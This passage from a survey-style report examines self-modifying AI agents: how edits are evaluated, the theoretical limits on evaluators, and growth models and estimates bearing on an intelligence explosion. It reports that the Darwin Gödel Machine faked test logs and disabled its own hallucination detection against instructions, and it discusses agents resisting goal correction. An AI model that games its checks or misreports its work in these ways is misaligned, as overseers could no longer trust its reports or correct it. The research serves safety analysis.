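A lighter approach is to let the system write advice for a fixed improver. HiSME, the system in *You Live More Than Once* (2026), records how useful each new skill proves and summarises the results in at most five rules of thumb for the part of the improver that produced it. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026) tested a similar guide, based on earlier failures, that explains what to revise and how. Over five rounds, every model that revised its own skills ended with a higher score when it had the guide. Without it, revision helped little and the results were unstable.

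One result suggests that the improver may matter less than the information it receives. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) compared two improvers that shared no code but received the same organised records of earlier failures and followed an otherwise identical procedure. On 86 tasks, one improver raised the score by 11.92 points, and the other raised it by 10.47 and 9.30 points in two runs. Replacing the improver changed the result by less than the normal variation between runs, and both improvers arrived at the same repair.

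This may not conflict with the hyperagent results. Both of these improvers were built on capable coding systems and had good records from the start. The first hyperagent had one line of instructions and a folder of raw results, and many of the tools it later wrote kept and analysed records. Editing the improver may therefore help most when it starts with poor information or without a good way to use it.

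## Judging whether a rewrite is an improvement

Even a good improver needs an evaluator to determine which of its edits helped. In nearly every system described so far, including hyperagents, the improver cannot edit that evaluator.

The evaluator is the hardest part to hand over to the system because it is used to catch mistakes in all the other parts. If the mail program adds a bad sorting rule, its mistake count rises, so it can remove the rule. But a bad edit to the script that counts mistakes may lower the count, and the program would then keep the edit.

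Chen and colleagues found this bottleneck in every kind of self-improvement they surveyed. They rank evaluators by reliability, with formal verifiers such as proof checkers at the top and a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom. Researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked evaluators. Models that train on their own answers improve in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers, and do worse elsewhere. For evaluators near the bottom, Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Huang and colleagues that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

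### No program can recognise every improvement

No evaluator can correctly judge from the code, for every possible new version, whether it is better than the current one. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers properties of a program's behavior, meaning the outputs it gives for its inputs, rather than properties of its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

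Kleene's recursion theorem gives a short proof. Suppose somebody has a program D that always finishes and always says correctly whether a mail sorter is better than the current one. Take one sorter, Good, that really is better, and another, Bad, that puts every letter in the junk folder. Since a program can use its own source code, the following program R must exist:

1. R reconstructs its own source.
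2. It runs D on that source.
3. If D answers "better", R sorts the mail exactly as Bad does. If D answers "not better", R sorts it exactly as Good does.

Whatever D answers about R is wrong, so D can't exist.

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang apply the theorem to self-improvement. They give each program a utility that depends only on what the program computes, and set a threshold that a new version has to reach. If some programs reach the threshold and others don't, every evaluator that always gives an answer will accept some program that falls short or reject one that reaches it.

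The theorem rules out a perfect evaluator but does not show how often a real one will be wrong. R is a contrived program, and an improver is unlikely to produce anything like it by accident. The theorem also applies to evaluators that must handle every possible program. An evaluator may be able to work out exactly what every possible sorter does if the improver can only add keyword rules, but not if the improver can write any code.

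### What limited evidence can establish

The time limit in Zhang, Yuan and Zhang's self-editing program avoids the problem, because an evaluator can run any program for a fixed number of steps and see what it does. But the result covers only those steps and the inputs tested, so a sorting program that works for a week and then deletes everything will pass a week-long test.

Testing a rewrite on a random sample can show roughly how well it will perform on untested cases. If a new mail sorter correctly files 930 letters out of 1,000 chosen at random, its true success rate is probably between 91% and 95%. This estimate holds only if future mail resembles the sample and nobody used the same letters to choose the sorter.

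A proof can settle whether a particular rewrite is an improvement, as in the Gödel machine. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the machine doesn't have to decide every case and can wait to apply a rewrite until it finds a proof.

Even a small error rate matters in a long search, because most proposed rewrites don't help. Suppose 1 in 100 proposed rewrites is an improvement, and the evaluator accepts 90% of the improvements and 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 90 improvements and 495 other rewrites. About 85% of the accepted rewrites are then not improvements, even though the evaluator judges about 95% of proposals correctly.

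### Overfitting the tests

The errors get worse when a system reuses the same tests. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives the example of a learner that uses the sign of a polynomial to divide points on a line into two classes. It can raise the degree of the polynomial whenever that improves its score. A polynomial of degree 9 can match any labelling of ten points, even one made by tossing a coin. With labels like these, the learner could get a perfect score on the ten points and still be right only half the time on new ones. A coding agent that keeps adding tools, templates and checks until it passes a visible set of tests runs the same risk.

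An edit can raise a system's score today but widen the range of things the system might become so much that the available data are no longer enough to identify the good ones. Wang and colleagues call this the utility–learning tension. They measure the range by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For classifiers that label points on a line by the sign of a degree-d polynomial, it is d + 1.

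The main theorem covers all the classifiers a system could reach by editing itself. A fixed sample size is enough to learn from, whatever the data look like, if and only if this whole family has a finite VC dimension. If edits can raise the dimension without limit, no sample size is large enough for every case.

They also propose a "Two-Gate" rule, which accepts an edit only if it meets two conditions:

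- The error on separate validation data falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- The new version belongs to a family with a limited VC dimension, which the designer fixed before looking at the validation data.

Here ε is the most that any measured error in the family is likely to be off by, and τ is the smallest real gain worth accepting. The rule doubles ε because the old version's measured error might be too high and the new version's too low. If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.08, and the true error then very probably falls by at least 0.02. If the true error starts at 0.30 and the best version in the family has an error of 0.10, the system can accept at most ten edits.

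These guarantees cover the worst case, so they require many tests. Any real program has a size limit, which makes the family finite, but for a scaffold of up to 100,000 characters, a standard bound of this kind still requires about 28 million tests to bring ε down to 0.10. The strongest agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) took 200 tests. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often do well where such bounds guarantee nothing, so a missing guarantee isn't evidence that a system has overfitted. A less demanding check is to keep some tasks out of the search and use them once, on the final agent. This can reveal overfitting but can't guide the search, because the search would soon overfit to those tasks too.

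*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to human correction. An agent trained on human feedback has to generalise from a limited number of corrections. If self-editing has widened the agent's range too far, it may follow those corrections only in the cases it has seen. This is possible, but a theorem about worst cases doesn't show that it is likely.

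### Gaming the score

A system can also raise its score by interfering with the measurement. Sakana AI reports that the DGM sometimes falsely claimed to have run tests and produced a fake record showing that they had passed. The record became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

The researchers next gave the DGM a score for not inventing results and asked it to improve that score. Many of its solutions addressed the problem, but in some cases it got a perfect score by disabling the detection of invented results, despite instructions not to.

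The scoring rule relied on evidence that the agent's own code produced, so the agent could do this by changing that code, without editing the rule. A fixed evaluator therefore needs evidence that the agent can't alter. The researchers caught the problem because the DGM keeps a record of every change, but only after it had happened.

### Whether an agent would change its own goal

An agent that plans ahead might find it easier to replace its goal than to achieve it. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent would normally avoid this, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's later versions still pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues worked out when this argument holds. They built on Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's 2011 formal models, in which some of an agent's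 actions change its future program.

One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that finds a way to change its own goal. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the agent earns one point per win, has 100 games left and expects to win 60. It discovers a command that would replace its goal with an easier one, which gives a point for every game, won or lost. After switching, it would have no reason to play well and would win only about 5 games. Whether it switches depends on how it calculates the value of doing so:

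| Type of agent | Goal it uses to score future games | How it expects to play after switching | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Makes no difference | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | As well as now | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | Its present goal | Badly | 60 | 5 |

The hedonistic agent switches. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can never do better than to give itself a goal that every outcome satisfies. The ignorant agent values the options equally, so it might switch or otherwise damage itself by accident.

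The realistic agent keeps its goal. If it starts with an optimal policy for that goal, every later version of itself will also act optimally by the original goal. It can still make harmless edits, such as speeding up its code. This theorem covers all optimal policies, whereas an earlier result by Bill Hibbard showed only that some optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. Orseau and Ring had already discussed an equivalent way of valuing the future.

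Everitt and colleagues call part of this "nearly tautological", since an agent that judges everything by its present goal will obviously do well by that goal. The theorem also makes a demanding assumption, that the agent knows what each self-edit will do. Today's language-model agents often don't. Gödel Agent, for example, accidentally damaged its own code. Nor does the theorem cover an agent that tampers with its own inputs. The chess agent could keep its goal and still alter the program that reports whether it has won.

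Keeping a goal stable also has drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant it to learn its goal gradually, it may want to stop learning. Omohundro's argument therefore gives some reassurance about an agent with a good goal, but makes an agent with a bad goal more worrying.

A search over programs can act like the hedonistic agent even if none of the programs plans anything. Suppose the mail program's scoring script is part of its file, and the search scores each new version with its own script. The search will select the version with the most generous script. To compare versions as the realistic agent does, it would have to score each new version with the old script.

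### Why limits have to sit outside the program

A designer might try to make a rule permanent by writing it into the program, for example "never delete a letter". Zhang, Yuan and Zhang show that this can't work for a program that can rewrite all of itself. They rely on their completeness theorem, by which such a program can reach any text through some series of self-edits:

1. The rule is part of the source code, so some series of edits removes it.
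2. An evaluator that rejects those edits doesn't make the rule secure, because some series of edits removes the evaluator.
3. Only something that the program can't write to can make the rule permanent.

The result shows that a program could remove its rule, not that any particular program would. A realistic agent might have full access to the rule and no reason to change it. But someone would have to show this separately for each program, and no general method can do it.

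Wang and colleagues face the same difficulty with their Two-Gate rule. An agent might weaken the gate if doing so would raise its utility. They say the gate has to be unchangeable, enforced from outside, or protected by a further gate. A further gate would also need protection, and they don't claim to have solved this regress.

If the mail server were set to refuse deletions, that setting would stay in force however the mail program changed its own file. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang recommend a human veto over self-edits, regular outside audits, and control equipment that the system can't reach physically or through its administrative permissions. They regard human oversight as the only natural boundary at present. That claim goes beyond the theorem, whose requirement read-only memory would also meet. The theorem covers only a program's edits to its own source, so it can't show that an outside limit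 will hold against an agent that can act on other computers.

### Evolving the evaluators with the agents

Agents can outgrow an evaluator that never changes. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves the agents and the evaluator together. Its name comes from the biologist Leigh Van Valen's "Red Queen" hypothesis that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

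The Red Queen Gödel Machine (RQGM) uses the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each program in its archive contains task agents, evaluators and an improver that can edit all of them. In one experiment, a task agent writes scientific papers and an evaluator reviews them:

1. For a period called an epoch, one reviewer stays frozen and judges all the papers.
2. Meanwhile, the search produces rival reviewers and tests them on an anchor, a fixed set of papers with known human decisions to accept or reject.
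3. At the end of the epoch, the best rival takes over if it has a better record on the anchor than the frozen reviewer.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, so that it never compares papers marked to different standards. It scores old agents again only when the search returns to them.

Each epoch ends after twice as many evaluations as the one before, which keeps the total work of rescoring agents proportional to the length of the search. The system also ranks reviewers by a value that their true accuracy probably exceeds. A reviewer that judged 80 of 100 papers correctly gets about 0.73, so it ranks above one that judged 9 of 10 correctly, which gets about 0.64.

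A fixed reviewer can stop separating better papers from worse ones. By the end of a run in which the reviewer was never replaced, it was accepting all 75 of the writer's validation papers. It matched 78% of the human decisions on the anchor, while the reviewer in a run with replacements matched 91%, though on only 57 papers.

In their main experiments, Iacob and colleagues compared the RQGM with a similar search that kept its evaluators fixed:

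| Task | Fixed evaluators | RQGM |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE, long programming tasks | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot, programming exercises | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Paper writing, average acceptance rate | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Proof writing, average grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are weak evidence, because each system had only one run per benchmark. The lead is two tasks out of 28 on DeepSWE and three out of 166 on Polyglot. On DeepSWE, the evolving code reviewer probably didn't guide the search much. Before the winning coder appeared, every reviewer in use accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the tests. The gain may have come from edits to code that the coder and the reviewer shared, or from chance.

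The gap in paper writing is much larger, at nearly the same search cost. But all four judges were automated, and they accepted between 2% and 81% of the RQGM writer's papers. The result shows that the writer got more papers past automated reviewers, but does not show that it did better science. In proof writing, one of the three graders had evolved with the RQGM's prover. Without that grader, the prover's average falls to 4.03, still above the fixed search's 3.60 but slightly below the human-designed prover's 4.08.

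The RQGM can also change what it rewards in an evaluator. The reviewer from the fixed search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human ones, so Iacob and colleagues gave the RQGM's reviewers extra credit for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind. But its agreement with human decisions fell from 84% to 80%, while the fixed search's reviewer reached 88%. Equal acceptance rates are fair only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody checked.

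### How much of the evaluator should stay fixed

The RQGM still has a fixed evaluator, but it now evaluates the reviewers instead of the papers. The RQGM can't change the anchor, the rule for replacing reviewers, or the code that applies them.

This limits progress. If the system could score reviewers exactly on an anchor of 100 papers, it could replace the reviewer at most 100 times, because each new one would have to get at least one more paper right. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even a good anchor confines the evaluators to the decisions it contains, and that a biased one can mislead them. Human decisions about which papers to accept are themselves unreliable.

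This is a good reason to replace a standard that no longer helps identify improvements, but not to let the system write the new one. The new standard needs new information about what counts as good work. The system can't get that by editing its own standard, so it has to come from outside, for example from new human judgements, experiments or programs that people actually run. People can add this evidence without letting the system edit the standard itself.

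The work is slow, and it is hardest in fields where people disagree about quality. Chen and colleagues also point out that making an evaluator more reliable doesn't settle what deserves evaluation, which has to be decided first.

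## The argument that self-modification makes progress accelerate

The argument is that a better improver finds the next improvement sooner, and that improvement makes it better again, so progress accelerates. This argument is older than any of the systems described so far. A perfect evaluator would not guarantee acceleration, because an improver that kept only the edits that help could still improve more slowly every year.

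### From ultraintelligent machines to hyperagents

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at all intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". This conclusion goes further than his premises, which establish that the machine could outdo its designers at design once, by some amount, but not that its successor could outdo it by as much.

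Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put rates on a loop of this kind. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Then

dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c.

By the first equation, yearly spending of R adds artificial researchers, and adds more of them as computing gets cheaper. By the second, a larger community makes computing cheaper faster. Solomonoff chose A so that the original human community would double x every four years on its own. Combining the equations gives

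dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R.

Once c is large, a community twice the size grows four times as fast, so c reaches infinity in a finite time. With R = 0.1, enough to buy a tenth of a community each year at the starting price, this takes about 11 years. With ten times the spending, it still takes a little under five years.

Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally, noting that infinities in science usually mean that the equations have broken down. He still thought 100-fold growth very likely within the 11 years. The machines in his equations speed up progress by being numerous and cheap, without ever rewriting themselves, so self-modification isn't the only possible source of this feedback.

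In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers turned Good's passage into explicit premises. The crucial one is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent, the 49th generation is over 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. If the gain instead halves each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain levels off at about 21%.

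Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expected 10% gains to lead to larger ones. He reasoned that the gap between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person would design nothing of importance. This anecdote about people can't establish how quickly machines would improve.

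In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated how many further improvements each improvement leads to as the open question. He compared this number with k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a nuclear pile leads to. If the number is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, self-improvement grows steadily, as the world economy has, and if it is far above 1, self-improvement grows explosively.

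Yudkowsky also gave arguments for each outcome. Self-improvement would fizzle if the return on mental work grew only as the logarithm of that work. Then 1,000 units of work would return about 10 (using logarithms to base 2), and reinvesting those 10 would raise the return by less than 0.02. As evidence for an explosion, he cited human evolution, in which the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. Humans also couldn't use their discoveries to speed up their neurons, while an AI could rewrite its own algorithms. But the pace of evolution depended on how hard it was for natural selection to produce better brains, which may be a poor guide to the next gain in software.

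The agent papers of 2026 use a much shorter version of the argument. Zhang and colleagues write that once the mechanism of improvement can itself improve, progress can in principle become self-accelerating "and potentially unbounded". They cite Lu and colleagues' simulation of a simplified world with no obstacles to improvement.

### Continuing, speeding up and having no limit

Zhang and colleagues' sentence combines two claims, that progress speeds up and that it has no limit. Both assume that progress continues at all. Progress can have some of these properties without the others. A program that gains one point every month never speeds up, but it keeps improving and eventually passes any level, so its progress is unbounded. Another program might double its score every month until it reaches 100%, and then stop improving.

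"Speeding up" can mean that the gains get larger each year or that the growth rate rises. A savings account at 5% interest adds more money every year, but its growth rate never changes. In most recent economic work on AI, progress counts as accelerating only if the growth rate rises, which is a much stronger claim.

### A growth model

A simple equation covers all of these cases:

dC/dt = a · C^r.

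- C is the system's capability, starting at 1.
- dC/dt is how fast capability is rising.
- a is the speed of improvement at the start.
- r is the feedback exponent, which determines how strongly capability affects the speed of further improvement.

With r = 0, capability has no effect on the speed, as with a fixed improver that adds the same amount every year. With r = 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed. For any r other than 1, the solution is

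C(t) = [1 + (1 − r)at]^(1/(1 − r)),

and for r = 1 it is e^(at). If a is 0.1 a year, the four cases look like this:

| Year | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

Yearly gains grow in every column except the first, but the growth rate rises only in the last. After five years, the four systems are still so close that ordinary noise in test scores could hide the difference, even though the last system reaches infinity 15 years later. A short record of progress is therefore weak evidence about r.

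Self-reference allows r to be greater than 0 but doesn't determine its value. Suppose the improver works C^p times as fast as at the start, while each further gain takes C^q times as much work. Then r = p − q. In the two-program mail sorter, better sorting doesn't speed up the program that writes the rules, so p is 0. A coding agent that edits itself can have a positive p. But if p and q are both 1, r is 0, and even an agent that can rewrite all of its code gains the same amount every year as the fixed improver in the table.

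That agent would still beat a fixed improver facing the same rising difficulty. The fixed improver would have r = −1 and reach only 2.2 after 20 years, while the agent would reach 3. Self-reference can be useful even if progress never accelerates.

The value of r also depends on the scale. Chalmers points out that if an argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. If C doubles every seven years, its logarithm rises by the same amount every seven years, so r is 1 for C and 0 for its logarithm. Anyone who claims that progress is accelerating has to explain why the chosen scale is the one that matters.

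### Infinitely many doublings in a finite time

In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky reached infinity by a different route. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems now do the research. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' work in one year, and the two years' work after that in six months. If the first doubling counts as one unit of time, the total is

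1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2.

Infinitely many doublings fit into two units, or four years.

The unstated premise is that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If each takes twice as much work as the last, the faster thinking just offsets the extra work, and the series becomes 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is steady exponential growth. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 units of time, and growth slows. In the growth model, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before, so the halving series assumes that r is 2. It also assumes that only thinking takes time, with no waiting for factories or experiments. Yudkowsky later marked the essay as obsolete.

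### Improvements that get harder to find

Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples from AI. Researchers have already removed duplicated text from training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of data, and neither discovery can be made again.

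The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a sceptical paper by the philosopher David Thorstad adds evidence from hardware. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in hardware brought only linear gains in performance.

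This is good evidence against expecting intelligence to rise in proportion to hardware, but whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a fixed gap in points always means the same odds of winning. Linear gains therefore mean that each newer program has the same odds of beating the one before it, which isn't obviously a sign of failing returns. Yudkowsky also noted that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, and an AI that rewrites its own software would be working on the algorithms.

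The more general reply is that growth depends on the number of researchers as well as on how quickly research gets harder. In farming or drug development, a discovery doesn't create new researchers. But if AI systems do the research, better software lets the same computers run more of them, and growth speeds up if their number rises faster than the difficulty. Bloom's evidence shows that q is large in many fields, but whether growth speeds up also depends on p.

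### Steps that can't go any faster

Suppose a round of self-improvement takes ten days, and two of those days go to a test that can't run any faster. If the improver does the other eight days' work four times as fast, the round takes four days, a 2.5-fold speed-up. If it works 100 times as fast, the round takes 2.08 days, a 4.8-fold speed-up. Even an infinitely fast improver needs the two days for the test, so the limit is fivefold. In general, if a fraction f of the original time can't be shortened, the speed-up can't exceed 1/f, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

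The rule limits how fast the rounds can go, but it doesn't limit how capable the system can become. If every round still makes the system 10% better, its capability grows exponentially for as long as those gains last, at up to five times the previous rate, but that rate can't keep rising.

One reply is that the fixed share may shrink. If the system learns to do half of the slow work itself, f falls from 20% to 10% and the limit rises to tenfold. Another reply is that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage on others, as in Tadepalli's model of AI research. If people still have to do 20% of the tasks and no substitution is possible, unlimited AI labour raises research output fivefold, as in the ten-day example. With the moderate degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses as a baseline, the limit is about 62-fold. Output is limited in both cases, but the limit depends on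 the degree of substitution, which nobody has measured well for AI research.

### Experiments, computing power and training time

AI researchers also need computing power to run experiments. If the number of automated researchers doubles while the hardware stays fixed, each has half as much computing power for experiments.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Wu, finds that whether a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily thinking can replace computing power. If it is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for the shortage, and an explosion driven by software alone is possible. If it is below 1, computing power limits what any number of researchers can achieve. Software progress would then explode only if it could do so with a constant number of human researchers,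 in which case automation wouldn't be needed.

Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu's estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Chan and colleagues trace the disagreement to uncertainty about whether useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible. Small experiments can mislead researchers about large models, but researchers already extrapolate successfully from very small experiments, and automated researchers might learn to do it better.

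Training also takes time, and a large run can last three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, replies that better algorithms have made experiments and training more efficient, so both could get progressively shorter. This is plausible, but a developer who uses a twofold gain in efficiency to halve the training time can't also use it to train a better model.

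Yudkowsky's example of the first nuclear pile shows how much the length of a cycle matters. At k = 1.0006, the pile's output doubled every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. Without that delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k.

### Frozen models and physical limits

Agents that edit only their scaffold have a nearer ceiling. Suppose that K is the best result any scaffold can get from a given foundation model. A simple way to include it is

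dC/dt = a · C^r · (1 − C/K).

When C reaches four-fifths of K, progress is only a fifth as fast as it would be without the ceiling, and it approaches zero as C approaches K, however large r is. Hyperagents and the other coding agents keep their models frozen, so their progress would eventually flatten out even with strong feedback in the scaffold.

A better model raises K. If people supply the model, the new progress comes from them, not from the agent's self-modification. If the system trains the model itself, the model becomes part of the loop, but the loop then also requires the computing power and training time that scaffold edits avoid.

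Physical limits are much further away. Chalmers accepts that finite energy and the known laws of physics rule out infinite progress, but thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the limit. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tried to estimate how far software could improve. They put a human lifetime of learning at about 10²⁴ operations and assumed that training an AI able to automate AI research would take about 10²⁸, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain before the AI learns as efficiently as a person. Adding possible gains beyond human learning, they guessed that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient. If that is even roughly right, physical limits still allow a great deal of acceleration.

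### Estimates of the returns to AI research

Most attempts to measure the feedback concern a whole AI company and not a single program that edits itself. In the scenario that Davidson and Houlden study, AI systems have taken over all of the company's AI research, and they improve its software while its hardware stays fixed. If S is the level of software, the model is

dS/dt = a · S^(λα) · S^(1 − β).

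The first power of S appears because better software means more automated researchers. The number λ is lower when parallel researchers duplicate each other's work, and α is lower when research depends more on computing power and less on thinking. The number β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. The feedback exponent is therefore 1 + λα − β.

Researchers usually report the ratio λα/β instead. They also call it r, but this report uses ρ for clarity. ρ is the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. Both the exponent and ρ pass 1 when λα equals β, so progress accelerates if ρ is above 1 and slows if it is below.

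But the two can differ greatly in size. Davidson and Houlden's median values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and ρ = 1.2. These give an exponent of only 1.05, so each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the last. Progress would become twice as fast only after 20 doublings, a millionfold improvement. The halving series, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last, needs an exponent of 2.

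Tadepalli compares several published estimates. They include one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues and two by Ho and Whitfill.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of ρ | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Efficiency of language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision, then adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
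| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |

Most central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The estimates also share some data and authors, so they aren't six independent results.

Davidson and Houlden's figure depends heavily on judgement. They began with an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and made five adjustments:

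1. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable models.
2. They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run.
3. They lowered it to 3, because computing power for experiments would no longer grow.
4. They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever larger hardware to develop new algorithms for.
5. They lowered it to 1.2, because returns will probably get worse by 2030.

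Without the first adjustment, the same steps would give about 0.6, and progress would slow down. The evidence for that doubling came from small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity.

Tadepalli's calculation is simpler. The efficiency of AI models on a fixed set of tasks has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, and research staff about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio is 1.07. Doubling the research effort therefore makes the models about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed to keep up the pace. But computing power for experiments also grew over the same period. If it contributed to the gains, 1.07 is too high for research on fixed hardware, and Tadepalli's model doesn't account for the limit that fixed hardware would impose.

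The model adds a second condition. Earlier estimates assume that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli considers implausible, since no number of first-year students would do better AI research than a leading scientist. An explosion therefore requires AI systems both to become more efficient at the tasks they can do and to take over new tasks quickly enough. Human work becomes the bottleneck if they take over no new tasks, and the same computing power has to cover more and more tasks if they don't become more efficient. Tadepalli's central estimate for the second condition is 3.45, above the threshold of 1, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

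### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Forethought's summary contains the most direct argument from these figures to an intelligence explosion. Eth and Davidson found that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, and concluded that AI systems able to automate AI research could produce dramatically better systems within months.

Davidson and Houlden are more cautious. They give a 60% chance that such systems would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. Much of this speed-up comes from an initial jump when the automated researchers start work, which Davidson and Houlden expect to make software progress about eight times as fast. In their model, ρ starts at 1.2 and falls steadily as software approaches its limit. It drops below 1 a sixth of the way there, so progress would stop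 accelerating long before it ended.

Davidson and Houlden put the chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast in the *AI 2027* scenario at roughly 20%. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett were more skeptical. In 2025 they doubted that the loop would continue beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

Chan and colleagues consider an explosion possible and urge governments to prepare for one. They calculate that if ρ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation, and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would reach ten times its present pace within about 18 months. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. Their group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. It also includes Eth and Davidson, so its view isn't wholly independent of theirs.

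Some sceptics question the loop itself rather than the size of ρ. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that training on automatically checkable answers explains many recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics. Such gains need not extend to the other skills that self-improvement requires. He adds that a swarm of agents usually consists of copies of one model, and compares a closed loop of them to a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. Chen and colleagues similarly list loss of variety as a characteristic failure of self-improvement loops.

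Chalmers considered a version of the first worry in 2010. He argued that an intelligence explosion needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and that other abilities can improve with it if they are closely enough related. Experiments are needed to determine whether choosing good research questions is related closely enough to programming to improve with it.

Tadepalli made 200,000 random draws from the ranges of published evidence, and both conditions for an explosion held in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the draws reflect the spread of the evidence and not how likely each value is. The largest source of uncertainty was how fast AI models are becoming more efficient. Published estimates of this rate differ about tenfold. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared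 with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

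## What measurements show about acceleration

In the growth models, the outcome depends on quantities that researchers have to measure. They can do this fairly directly for a system that edits itself by saving frozen copies of the improver at several points in a run and giving each copy the same starting agent, task and amount of computing power. If later copies produce larger gains than earlier ones, the improver has become better at improving.

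A rising score doesn't by itself show that improvement is self-accelerating. In the invented example below, the "fresh start" columns show how many points each iteration's improver adds when it restarts from the original agent with a fixed budget.

| Iteration | A: score | A: gain from a fresh start | B: score | B: gain from a fresh start |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 14 | 4 | 40 | 30 |
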